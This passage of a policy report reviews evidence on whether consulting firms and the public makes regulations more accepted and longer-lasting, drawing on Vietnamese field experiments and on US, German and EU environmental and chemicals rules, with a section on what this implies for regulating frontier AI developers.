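Malesky and Taussig first measured views of the government's authority. Managers in a one-party state might not answer honestly if asked whether they accept its rule, so they were asked whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% among firms consulted on the draft and from 52% to 69% among the rest. The estimated difference between these increases is 6.8 percentage points, about twice its standard error, so it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it narrowly fails in a simpler version of the analysis. The question is also more about competence than fairness. Agreement rose by 17 points among firms that were not consulted, which is more than the 6.8 points associated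 with consultation. All of these firms had at least dealt with the chamber and heard something encouraging about it, which may explain the rise, but the researchers had no comparison group without such contact and so cannot rule out a general trend.

The firms' actions are better evidence than their survey answers. After adjusting for size, sector and location, Malesky and Taussig found that consulted firms were 9.3 percentage points more likely to let the auditors in than informed firms (standard error 3.1) and 7.6 points more likely than the control group (standard error 3.4). J-PAL and the study's own text give 9.3 as the gap with the control group, but the study's tables show that it is the gap with the informed group. Opening a factory to an expert with links to the state is a real concession, and 38% of the firms interviewed again refused. However, the researchers' preregistered plan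 did not list access as a measure of compliance.

### Did consulted firms run safer factories?

The third outcome was compliance on the factory floor. Auditors rated each firm on the ten clauses kept in the final rule, and the firm's score was the share of relevant clauses it met. Consulted firms scored 5.5 points above informed firms (standard error 2.2) and 3.8 points above the control group (standard error 1.8). When the analysis adjusts for differences between auditors, the gap with the control group falls to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

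These scores depend heavily on the researchers' decision to count every firm that refused an audit as having zero compliance, reasoning that a firm with a safe factory has little to hide. Dividing each group's average score by the share of its firms that let auditors in gives an average of about 60% for the inspected factories in all three groups. So consulted firms scored higher because more of them let auditors in, not because their inspected factories were safer.

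Consultation may still have improved safety. If it persuaded reluctant firms with worse factories to admit auditors, those factories would have lowered the consulted group's average and hidden an improvement elsewhere. Malesky and Taussig tested this possibility in two ways. They first assigned a range of hypothetical scores to the factories that auditors did not see. The effect of consultation remained statistically significant as long as those factories met less than about a third of the clauses on average, and it disappeared at 60%, roughly the level in the factories that auditors saw. They then looked only at districts where more than 80% of firms had let auditors in. Consulted firms scored about 6 points higher there too, but with only 207 firms the standard error was about 5 points. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that consultation made firms more cooperative, and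 weaker evidence that it made their workers safer.

### Why the consulted firms cooperated

Malesky and Taussig attribute the effect to legitimacy. They argue that managers who had a chance to comment became more willing to accept the state as a regulator. They reject other explanations for two reasons. Firms that received information but had no chance to comment were no more cooperative than the control group. When 97 of these firms, picked at random, also received the government's report on how it had revised the draft, they did not become more cooperative either.

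The other reason is that few firms had won any concessions. Only 28% of the consulted firms made a comment specific enough for officials to use. Removing those firms, along with similar ones in the other groups, did not shrink the effect on access, and in most versions of the analysis the effect roughly doubled. The firms were therefore not cooperating in return for concessions.

The comments changed the text a little. The study's appendix lists three changes that came from firms: clearer requirements for washing facilities, permission to use a shield instead of a ten-metre gap between solvents and flames, and a better explanation of where an operator stands. The drafting committee made other changes for its own reasons, such as cutting the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to 15. One consulted firm had asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood in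 between, but the committee shortened it everywhere.

Some doubts about the legitimacy explanation remain. Consulted firms remembered the draft better than informed firms did, so answering questions about each clause may have taught managers more than watching a video did. It may also have led them to expect enforcement. The auditors came from the same chamber that had asked for the firms' opinions, so some managers may have been returning a courtesy to the chamber without thinking any better of the state.

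The consulted firms may also have overestimated their influence. In the later survey, 91% agreed that commenting had improved their opinion of the rule's quality, although most had offered nothing that could have changed the rule. This goodwill may not last if repeated consultations change little. In an earlier paper, *The danger of not listening to firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) studied how officials' responses affect participating firms. In a later summary of that work, they warn that ignoring participants can cause a backlash and make compliance worse than before.

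### Does it help to know that other firms were consulted?

Officials cannot visit every firm about every draft, so a cheaper method would be to consult some firms and tell the others about it. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, tested this in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the original trial. They invited 488 firms to an online survey about the same chemicals rule, and 121 managers replied. Each manager compared the old and new wording of fourteen clauses without knowing which was which. Malesky and Taussig told some managers, chosen at random, that safety experts had suggested the revisions, and told the others that more than 400 small and medium-sized firms had.

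Managers who learned that other firms had taken part were about 19 percentage points less likely to agree that officials use regulations to extract informal payments, but they were no more likely to prefer the rule's revised clauses. The sample was small, and 49 of the 121 managers gave no usable answer to the question about payments. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, though the gap was similar among the 72 who did answer. The survey did not measure whether anyone complied.

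The experiment also tested whether firms write rules that other firms find workable. Eight of the clauses had changed after consultation with firms, and six had changed on expert advice alone. Without knowing the source, managers chose the new wording about 60% of the time for the clauses that firms had influenced and 39% of the time for the others. But independent safety specialists judged that three of the eight revisions linked to firms made workers less safe, compared with one of the six others. The paper also attributes more changes to firms than the field study does, including the shorter welding distance, which the field study attributes to the committee.

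In one case, consultation worked as its supporters hope. The committee, which had no chemist, had copied much of its first draft from the internal standards of a large state-owned company. That company used only chemicals whose fires water can put out, so the draft required water-based extinguishers everywhere. Several firms pointed out that water does not put out fires in the chemicals they used, and the committee corrected the error. Otherwise, those firms would have had to break the rule to protect their workers.

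### Does the public care how a decision was made?

The evidence that procedure affects acceptance of rules is weaker for the wider public, who decide whether to defend them, than for the firms that obey them. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) ran 28 experiments on how citizens react to policy decisions. A typical experiment asked people to imagine that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools, and recorded which outcome they preferred. It then varied both the decision and how the municipality reached it, for instance through experts, elected councillors or a referendum. Other versions kept the same procedure but varied how fair it was, for example by changing whether experts let affected people speak first.

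People cared about fair procedures, as earlier research had found, but getting the decision they wanted had a much larger effect on their willingness to accept it. Their preferences include principles as well as self-interest. For example, someone may oppose a congestion charge because it hurts poor drivers.

Earlier studies had often missed this because they measured only the link between perceived fairness and acceptance. A procedure can raise acceptance only if people notice that it is fair and accept the decision for that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.4 points, and each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The procedure then raises acceptance by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose also that a welcome decision raises acceptance by 1.0 directly, and raises perceived fairness by 0.6 because people tend to think well of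 a process that gave them what they wanted. The welcome decision then raises acceptance by 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 in total, more than six times as much. A study that measured only perceived fairness and acceptance would find a strong relationship between them and might wrongly credit the procedure.

Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that had experimentally varied the procedure. Just three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Much of the research concerned decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit, rather than policies that affect everyone. Someone whose own case is at stake may value a hearing more than a citizen who reads that a consultation took place. This may be why the negotiators Freeman and Langbein interviewed, who had spent months negotiating, valued the process apart from what they gained.

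In a separate study that combined a survey experiment with a real case, Esaiasson found that citizens rewarded politicians more for listening and explaining themselves than for following majority opinion. These efforts helped only if citizens believed that the politicians had paid attention, and people on the losing side rarely believed it. Consultation is therefore least persuasive to the people most likely to campaign for repeal.

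Public support also depends on who is seen to take part. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found that people favoured a role in climate policy for environmental groups and scientific institutions, but not for business. Changes to existing practice mattered more than the practice itself, and excluding civil society reduced popular legitimacy. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, concluded that governments could use such involvement to build support where the public is lukewarm about ambitious climate policy. However, support for a process is easier to win than acceptance of its costs, and the results of Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that much of that support would fade among people who dislike the resulting policy.

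### What carries over to frontier AI developers

The Vietnamese experiment gives little reason to expect that consultation alone will make the largest AI developers more compliant. Consultation raised access by about 12 points and compliance scores by 8 in firms with 10 to 200 employees, but its estimated effect was negative in firms with more than 200. Fewer than one firm in five had 50 or more employees, so the negative estimate rests on few cases and does not show that consulting large firms backfires. Large firms in the control group already had much higher compliance scores than small ones, perhaps because inspectors visit them more often.

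Consultation was also new to the smaller firms. In a 2016 survey, 61% of Vietnam's private firms thought the state favoured large, well-connected companies. An invitation to comment could change how a neglected factory owner saw the government. A leading AI developer already meets ministers and employs lobbyists, so it learns little from one more invitation about whether officials respect it.

In a small factory, the owner may read the rule, decide whether to obey it and work beside the chemicals. In a large AI company, different people do these things, and lawyers can look for the reading of a clause that costs least to follow, however fairly officials drafted it. The lawyers will also notice if the government ignored the company's comments, which makes a token consultation riskier than it was in Vietnam. Tyler's reasoning may still apply to the company's engineers and safety researchers,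 who can take a rule seriously or treat it as paperwork, but neither Vietnamese experiment tested employees.

The two industries also differ in who bears the harm. Malesky and Taussig point out that fires and injuries hurt the firms themselves, and that small owners often work on site. They doubt their result would extend, without further testing, to rules on pollution or food, where outsiders bear more of the damage. Many of the harms that AI safety rules address would also fall mainly on outsiders.

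When a government regulates only a few firms, it can consult all of them in person and inspect each one, so it does not need to rely on news of the consultation spreading. Consulting in person also avoids a possible weakness of ordinary notice and comment. Taussig and Malesky, in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, question whether consultation still improves compliance when it moves fully online.

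But average effects are less reassuring when one violation could do great damage. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of obeying a rule. The chance that all five obey is about 59%. If consultation raised each developer's chance to 95%, the chance that all five obey would rise to about 77%. That is a large gain from a small change in each developer, but the chance that at least one breaks the rule would still be nearly one in four.

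The finding about access may be the most useful for AI. Rules for frontier models often depend on companies letting outsiders examine systems that officials cannot inspect on their own. If consultation makes a company more willing to grant that access, regulators could learn of violations they would otherwise miss. That would help keep a rule effective even if the company respected the regulator no more than before.

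## Have environmental rules made with wide participation lasted?

The broadest evidence on participation in environmental policy is about how strong decisions were, not how long they lasted. In 2023 Newig and colleagues tested their three dimensions of participation (breadth, communication and power) on 305 public decisions in 22 Western democracies. Coders scored published case studies on all three dimensions and on the environmental provisions in the resulting plan, agreement or permit.

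All three dimensions were associated with stronger provisions, and participants' power over the decision was the most reliable predictor. Intensive communication was associated with stronger protection of nature but not of human health. Participants' own views also mattered considerably, so opening a process to people who care little about the environment may not help the environment.

The researchers also tried to control for what the agency in charge had wanted from the start, since an agency that favours strong protection may also be keener to consult. *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, a conference version of the analysis by Jager, Challies and colleagues, found high correlations between participation and strong decisions, but these largely disappeared after controlling for the agency's goals. In the 2023 version, the links with all three dimensions remained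 after this control. The benefit of giving participants real power appears in both versions, so it is the most reliable finding. But it still depends on coders judging an agency's original intentions from other people's accounts, and on cases that scholars had found interesting enough to write up.

Scoring a permit on the day an agency issues it cannot show whether a later government will revoke it. The group's *Pathways to Implementation* (Jager, Newig and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to addressing durability. It used nearly the same cases to study how participation works. Participation seemed to work partly by bringing participants' views closer together and partly by building their capacity to act. Both could plausibly make people more ready to carry out a decision years later, though the study did not follow the decisions that long.

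The group has found mixed evidence on whether participation improves the information behind a decision. Newig, Jager and colleagues expected decisions to be better where participants had learned more, but no measure of learning had a significant effect once they accounted for the process and its context. In *Understanding Learning in Water Governance*, Kochskämper (2021) similarly found in eight water-planning cases in three European countries that people who took part understood the issues better, but that this hardly affected how good the outcomes were.

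The effect may be different when officials learn from participants. *From Participation to Policy-Making*, by Challies, Newig and colleagues, compared the recommendations of participatory processes with the binding decisions governments then made. The decisions tended to be slightly weaker than the recommendations. They stayed closest to them where organisers had drawn most on participants' knowledge. Governments were less likely to adopt recommendations where a project burdened one neighbourhood and benefited everybody else. These results were preliminary.

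Newig, Kochskämper and colleagues (2017) compared three European water cases in a smaller study, *Can participation improve environmental governance?* They found the best plans and the best implementation where organisers ran a well-facilitated two-way dialogue and participants promised to take voluntary action. Three cases are too few to settle much, but it is at least easier to hold a group to a promise it has made publicly.

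None of this research follows rules through changes of government, but histories of individual rules do. The histories below include a rule that lasted and a rule that did not, for both wide and narrow participation. They can show why a particular rule did or didn't last, but not how often participation makes the difference, because they were chosen for their outcomes.

### The Roadless Rule

In October 1999 President Bill Clinton told the Forest Service to protect roadless land in national forests. The agency held more than 600 public meetings and received over a million comments. In January 2001 it issued the Roadless Rule, which barred most road building and logging on 58.5 million acres, almost a third of all national forest land. The final rule was stricter than the proposal because it added the limits on logging and covered Alaska's Tongass, the largest national forest, which the proposal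 had left for a later decision.

Opponents called the consultation unfair despite its scale, saying the Forest Service had hurried to finish before Clinton left office and had decided the result in advance. In 2001 a federal judge in Idaho blocked the rule, finding that the public had probably lacked the time and information to comment properly. George W. Bush's new administration did not appeal, but environmental groups that had campaigned for the rule did, and an appeals court lifted the block in December 2002.

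This is some of the clearest evidence that a coalition can keep a rule in force. Without those groups the Idaho order would have stood, because the government had stopped defending the rule. The groups appealed again when a judge in Wyoming struck the rule down in 2003. But they were large national organisations with their own lawyers, and they had wanted this protection long before the Forest Service consulted anyone. They might well have gone to court even if Clinton had written the rule alone.

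The Bush administration replaced the 2001 rule in 2005 with one that invited governors to propose protections for their own states. Several states and environmental groups sued, and in 2006 a judge in California reinstated the 2001 rule because the administration had not carried out the environmental analysis federal law required. Appeals courts upheld that decision in 2009 and the rule itself in 2011.

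The public file mattered more directly in the fight over the Tongass, which the Bush administration exempted in 2003. In 2001 the department had found that leaving the Tongass unprotected would risk serious harm to the forest, but in 2003 it found the opposite on the same facts. An appeals court rejected the exemption in 2015, holding under the standard from *Fox* that the department had not explained the change well enough. The court split six to five, so the exemption would have survived on the same file if one judge in the majority had voted the other way. The first Trump administration exempted the Tongass again in 2020, and the Biden administration reversed that in 2023.

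Idaho and Colorado had meanwhile obtained their own rules, which removed about 13.5 million acres from the national rule. The national rule now covers 45 million acres, according to ABC News' *Trump admin moves to allow logging and construction in national forests* (2026). In August 2026 the Forest Service proposed to rescind the entire national rule, according to the Department of Agriculture's announcement, which South Tahoe Now published as *USDA acts to remove roadless rule restrictions in place for 25 years* (2026). Wallace (2026), in *USDA advances Roadless Rule rescission plan*, reports the department's argument that local managers need more freedom to reduce the risk of wildfire and keep forests healthy. Berthel and Rose (2026), writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argue in *Trump Administration Readies the Axe for Nearly 45 Million Acres* that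 repeal would expose the country's last remaining wildlands to roads and logging.

The proposal changes nothing until the department issues a final rule. This attempt may be harder to defeat than the one in 2005 because this time the department has filed a draft environmental analysis with its proposal. The existing rule has lasted twenty-five years, a long time for a contested rule, partly because its opponents skipped procedural steps.

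### The Clean Power Plan

The Clean Power Plan drew several times as many comments as the Roadless Rule and never took effect. The EPA held eleven public listening sessions in 2013, before it had written a draft, and met states, utilities and campaigners hundreds of times. The final version, issued in 2015 after the comments, gave power companies two more years before the first limits applied and no longer counted consumers' energy savings when setting each state's target, but it raised the national goal from a 30% to a 32% cut in carbon dioxide from power stations between 2005 and 2030. Few American rules would score higher on who took part, how early, how openly and with what effect.

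Twenty-seven states and many companies sued over the Clean Power Plan. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended it by five votes to four, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal. The first Trump administration repealed the plan in 2019 and replaced it with a much weaker rule. An appeals court threw out both the repeal and the replacement in January 2021, but the plan did not come back into force. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to set limits that made the power industry move from coal to cleaner sources.

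The Court decided the case on statutory power, but the public comments may have contributed indirectly to the defeat. The Court demanded clear authorisation because the question had great economic and political importance, and a rule that draws comments from four million people is hard to present as routine. This is a guess about how judges see a rule, and the plan's cost and ambition would have raised the same issue without any comments. The Biden administration issued a narrower rule for power stations in 2024, and the next administration proposed repealing it little more than a year later.

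The sector met the plan's goal even though the rule itself did not last. Cheap gas, wind and solar power, rather than participation in the rulemaking, had cut its emissions by about 32% by 2019, eleven years ahead of schedule.

### The finding that greenhouse gases endanger health

In December 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding imposed no restrictions by itself, but under the Clean Air Act it required the agency to limit emissions from vehicles, and it supported most later federal climate rules. The EPA had held two public hearings and received about 380,000 comments, which it answered in eleven volumes.

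Those answers helped the finding survive in court. States and industry groups attacked its science, but in 2012 a federal appeals court rejected every challenge, citing the evidence the agency had assembled. The Supreme Court declined to review the finding. Some supporters of the first Trump administration urged repeal, but the administration left the finding in place for four years while it undid rules that depended on it. This is consistent with a thorough record deterring officials, though they may also have calculated that weakening the individual rules would achieve as much with less effort.

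The second Trump administration proposed repeal in July 2025 and received more than half a million comments. The proposal disputed both the science and the law, but the final repeal, in February 2026, relied only on the legal argument that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act does not cover pollution that causes harm by changing the global climate. The EPA ended the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles at the same time. Health and environmental groups sued in the federal appeals court in Washington within days, and about two dozen states followed.

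The record behind the finding seems to have made the agency change its argument. To contradict eleven volumes of answers, it would have had to explain, under *Fox*, why the earlier findings of fact were wrong. An argument about the statute avoids that requirement, and judges have decided such arguments for themselves since *Loper Bright*. The challengers can reply that the Supreme Court already held in 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. If the courts accept the new reading anyway, a later administration would need Congress to change the law before it could restore the finding, even if it consulted more widely or collected better science.

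### National monuments

The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a president protect federal land as a national monument by signing a proclamation, without having to consult anyone. Theodore Roosevelt proclaimed the Grand Canyon a monument in 1908. A local politician who held mining claims there fought the decision up to the Supreme Court and lost. By then, Congress had turned the monument into a national park.

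Franklin Roosevelt's Jackson Hole monument in Wyoming, proclaimed in 1943, met fiercer opposition. Ranchers drove cattle across the land in protest, the state sued, and Congress voted to abolish the monument, but Roosevelt vetoed the bill. In 1950 Congress added most of the land to Grand Teton National Park, and in exchange barred presidents from proclaiming new monuments in Wyoming without its consent. Such decisions lasted partly because tourism gave local people a stake in them. A 1938 opinion by the attorney general also helped, by holding that a president could create a monument but not abolish one. Several presidents shrank monuments, but none tried to abolish one outright.

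Bears Ears, in Utah, looks like the exception. Barack Obama proclaimed the monument in December 2016, Donald Trump cut it by about 85% a year later, and Joe Biden restored it in October 2021. Yet Obama had consulted more than the Act required. Five Native American tribes had proposed the monument, and the interior secretary had attended a large public meeting in Utah, where opinion was divided. Trump cut Bears Ears even though the interior department's 2017 review of monuments had drawn more than two million comments, most of them in favour of keeping protections. The tribes sued, but Biden restored the monument before any court decided whether the cut was lawful, so the outcome depended on an election.

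Bears Ears had more consultation behind it than many national monuments that had none, yet it fared worse. Age and controversy explain this better than procedure does. By 2017 the Grand Canyon had been famous for a century, while Bears Ears was less than a year old and had divided Utah, whose politicians had influence with the president. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the 1938 opinion and advised that presidents may abolish monuments, so the survival of Bears Ears now depends on who is president.

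Notice and comment can make a proclamation's protections harder to undo. In April 2025 Trump opened much of a Pacific marine monument to commercial fishing, and the federal fisheries agency told boats by letter that they could start. In August a judge in Hawaii stopped them. The judge held that the agency could not use a letter to set aside the fishing ban, which it had earlier written into its own regulations through notice and comment. The regulations delayed the change, although the agency could still repeal them by the same procedure.

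### Germany's heating law

In 2023 Germany's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats set out to require that new heating systems run on at least 65% renewable energy. A tabloid published a leaked draft in February and ran a long campaign against it. The ministries asked associations to comment on the text at the start of April, and the cabinet approved it on 19 April. The coalition parties then argued until mid-June, when they agreed to rewrite much of the bill.

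Members of parliament received more than a hundred pages of amendments on a Friday. The committee heard experts the following Monday, and the coalition planned the final vote for the Friday of that week. Thomas Heilmann, a Christian Democrat, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene, arguing that members could not do their work on such a timetable. On 5 July the court ordered parliament not to vote that week. In this interim order, the court weighed the harm of a delay against the harm to members' rights but did not decide whether the timetable broke the constitution.

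Parliament passed the bill unchanged in September, although the court had given members two months to read it. The law took effect in January 2024. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to abolish it, and in February 2026 they agreed on the outline of a replacement that would drop the 65% requirement.

Haste may hurt a law mainly when the law also asks millions of households to pay for something. The rush to pass the heating law gave its opponents a second complaint besides the cost of heat pumps. But the court's order came after months of hostile coverage, most of it about money and the fear of a ban on boilers. Other rushed laws have caused no such trouble. In 2022 parliament took about ten days to pass an act to speed up liquefied gas terminal projects, and no later government has campaigned to abolish it.

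### Does participation weaken the rules it protects?

A sceptic could accept that participation sometimes helps a rule survive but object that it does so by weakening the rule. On this view, the firms that pay for a rule have the most reason to attack it, and officials use consultation to placate them with concessions.

Woods (2016) offers evidence for part of this argument, suggesting that better public access to environmental agencies can lead to weaker rules by empowering industry. American states differ in how open their rulemaking is. Some guarantee a right to comment in writing or in person, some require wider public notice, and some let citizens petition to amend or repeal a rule. Woods compared these requirements with what environmental regulation cost industry. Where private parties had more direct access to the agency, industry's costs were lower, however strong the state's environmental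 and business groups were.

Access to the elected politicians who review rules was associated with higher costs for industry where the environmental movement was strong, and with lower costs where manufacturers were strong. Politicians seem to respond to whichever side is better organised, while agencies lean towards industry either way.

Cost is an imperfect measure of protection, though. If a firm shows an agency a cheaper way to make the same cut in pollution, the rule costs less but protects people just as well. States also did not adopt open procedures at random, and the states that adopted them may have wanted lighter regulation anyway.

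Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 EPA rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries such as boat building and coke ovens. They used the agency's own files to tally who had contacted it and when.

| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
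| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The proposals were open to everyone, but industry had already spent years discussing them with the EPA. Officials needed factory data that only the firms had. Public interest groups had put their effort elsewhere. Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73% of these rules by a deadline, almost certainly because such groups had sued over missed dates. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these lawsuits may have backfired, since a rushed agency depends even more on the firms that hold the data.

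The EPA made about thirteen significant changes to each rule after taking comments, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. It turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The more comments industry sent, the more weakening changes followed (a correlation of 0.56). These figures are rough because the researchers could not tell large changes from small ones, and the student coders often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public interest groups.

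Newig studied a different kind of participation, which may explain why these results look like the reverse. Most American commenters can only write to an agency, which then decides alone, while Newig's strongest results come from processes that gave participants a share of the decision. The mix of people also differs. One side was nearly absent from the air toxics files, and Jager, Challies and colleagues likewise found weaker protection of nature where groups that wanted to exploit a resource were well represented. Participation can therefore push rules in either direction, because it gives more influence to whoever turns up with information and time, unless the organisers correct for that.

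There is also little sign that the weaker rules lasted better. The EPA revised about 70% of the air toxics rules at least once, and revised those an average of five times each. Most revisions skipped notice and comment. About 13% of all revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests relief for industry, but many others were technical corrections that did not weaken the rules. Wagner and colleagues had no comparable set of rules with balanced participation, so they could not say whether these rates were high. The individual histories do not support the sceptic either. The Roadless Rule became stricter during consultation and has stood for about 25 years. The German coalition softened its heating law before the vote, and the next government still promised to scrap it.

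In the air toxics study, Wagner and colleagues also point out that after the EPA issues a rule, anyone who sues can negotiate a settlement with it in private, a stage that most consultations never reach. They cite Coglianese's account of a rule on wood preserving, on which 267 individuals and groups had commented. Three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had worked hard on the rule and won changes to it, but they did not join the case, and the litigation undercut those changes.

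## Have chemicals rules made with wide participation lasted?

Few American rules have gone through as much public argument as the EPA's ban on asbestos, but a court struck most of it down about two years after the agency issued it. Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral fibre that manufacturers used in insulation, cement and brakes. Inhaling it causes cancer. In 1979 the EPA announced that it was considering controls under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals.

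In addition to notice and comment, the Act required a hearing where anyone with an interest could give evidence and opponents could cross-examine witnesses about disputed facts. Rothschild (2023), whose history *Unreasonable Risk* draws on the EPA's internal papers, counts 25 groups that testified and nine days on which EPA officials faced cross-examination. The file grew to about 45,000 pages. The final rule, issued in July 1989, would have phased out almost all asbestos products in three stages.

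### Why the asbestos ban failed

Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back to the EPA in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges found two serious procedural faults. The EPA had not let companies cross-examine all of its main witnesses, which the judges thought wrong but not enough on its own to overturn the rule. It had also waited until the hearings were over to announce that it would estimate people's exposure to some products from data on similar ones. These estimates made up most of the analysis for certain products. Nobody had had a chance to challenge them, so the judges refused to treat them as adequate support for the rule.

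Better consultation would have fixed both of those faults, but not the conflict with the statute. The Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and a ban was the most burdensome measure on its list. The agency compared a ban with no further action under the Act, and looked at five versions of the ban that differed only in their dates. It never worked out how many lives a milder measure would save, or at what cost. The Act also required judges to look for "substantial evidence", a stricter test than they usually apply to agency rules.

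The EPA also weakened its case for the ban by counting the lives saved only up to 2000, although asbestos cancers can take decades to appear. It treated all lives saved later as an unmeasured benefit. On these figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million.

Rothschild argues that the EPA could have defended the ban if it had calculated the costs and benefits properly. In 1984, the agency expected its first drafts to prevent 2,279 deaths, all among workers. Rothschild adds deaths from other diseases and among the general public, bringing the total to about 4,400, and values each life at $3.7 million, the middle of the range in the agency's own guidance. Discounting future costs and benefits by 3% a year gives benefits of nearly $7.5 billion and costs of $5.8 billion. At the 10% rate favoured by the White House budget office, the benefits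 fall to $1.4 billion and the costs to $1.9 billion, so the case for the ban depended partly on the discount rate. Newer estimates of the risk to people in cities would soon have justified the ban at either rate.

The 1984 drafts never reached the public. The asbestos industry lobbied the budget office, which held them back for nearly two years, until Congress investigated. While the EPA waited and then held its hearings, the workplace safety regulator tightened its own limits and companies stopped using asbestos in several products. That left fewer deaths for a ban to prevent. By 1989 the EPA expected the ban to prevent only 202 cancers, at a cost of at least $450 million. Private lobbying therefore caused much of the delay that weakened the case for the ban, but the open part of the process also took nearly three years.

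A court struck down most of the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban before it took effect, so the question of compliance hardly arose. The remainder covers only new uses of asbestos, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Rothschild found that political considerations, more than the judgment itself, explain why the agency never revised the ban. Wide participation did not cause the main legal defect, but the extra hearing rights gave manufacturers more grounds for complaint.

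### The bargain of 2016

For years almost everyone in Washington blamed the asbestos defeat on the Act's requirement to weigh costs against benefits. Environmental groups therefore wanted the EPA to judge a chemical's risk on health grounds alone. The chemical industry wanted preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws. By the 2010s the states had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards, and because companies rarely make a different product for each state, the strictest state often set the standard for the whole country. After Maine restricted bisphenol A in children's products, the toymaker Hasbro removed it from its entire range.

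Congress gave each side part of what it wanted in the Lautenberg Act of 2016, which amended the 1976 law. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk" without considering cost, which it considers only when choosing how to control the risk. The Act also removed the "least burdensome" test. In return, once the EPA finds that a particular use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict that use.

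Many organisations took part in the bargaining. In *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, credits the amendments to years of negotiation with environmental, public health, animal rights and labour groups. The Environmental Defense Fund dealt directly with industry. Many others opposed the 2015 draft, including eight state attorneys general, the Environmental Working Group, Earthjustice, nurses' associations, the steelworkers' union and an organisation for people affected by asbestos. Senator Barbara Boxer of California called the draft "worse than the existing statute."

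These objections changed the most important clause. The final law kept state restrictions made before 22 April 2016, gave states up to a year and a half to act after the EPA picked a chemical for study, and left state laws on air and water pollution alone. Some opponents still voted no, but the House approved the final text by 403 votes to 12.

Rothschild thinks the reformers traded away state powers to fix the wrong problem. According to archival records, the asbestos rule's troubles arose because the budget office interfered and the EPA was reluctant to count the deaths a ban would prevent and put a dollar value on them. An agency can make the same mistakes when it assesses risk without considering cost. During the first Trump administration, the EPA avoided finding unreasonable risks by leaving out exposures that other laws covered and by underestimating harm to health. Consultation is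 supposed to give lawmakers better information, but here the negotiators on both sides accepted the same mistaken history, and the documents that would have corrected it were in a government archive.

The amended Act has stayed in force for ten years, but the protections made under it are less secure. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and industry groups challenged the ban in the same appeals court as before. In 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan within weeks. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* describes the EPA reconsidering its rule on carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent, and repeatedly postponing parts of another rule while courts wait.

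Congress has also begun reconsidering the Act itself. In 2016 it let the EPA charge companies fees for reviewing chemicals, but only for ten years. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) explains that renewing the fees, which almost everyone supports, gives lawmakers a chance to change the rest of the law. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes drafts that House and Senate committees published in January and February 2026. The House draft would rewrite the criteria for regulating chemicals already on sale. According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, the Senate draft changes those provisions much less and focuses on speeding up the review of new chemicals.

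The groups behind the 2016 bargain have reacted differently to the House draft. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Draft House Bill Would Gut Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) condemned it on the day it appeared and cited a poll in which 82% of people favoured the existing law. This is what one would expect if taking part in negotiating a law leads groups to defend it, though the group had campaigned on toxic chemicals for decades before the negotiations. Business groups kept the preemption they had won and asked for more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the House committee that delays in the EPA's reviews justified "targeted reforms". In August, more than thirty scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, as SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) records.

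The fees were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In mid-November, Aidala (2026, *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*) thought Congress might still renew them before the new members arrived in January, because the fees raise money, but did not expect larger changes. Democrats, who attacked the House draft, will control both chambers from January. If the law survives this attempt unchanged, the crowded calendar and the election will explain its survival at least as much as the coalition of 2016 does.

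### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), puts the burden of proof on companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year can't sell it without registering it and providing information about its safety, a principle officials call "no data, no market". By contrast, in 1976 Congress let tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale in America stay there without testing.

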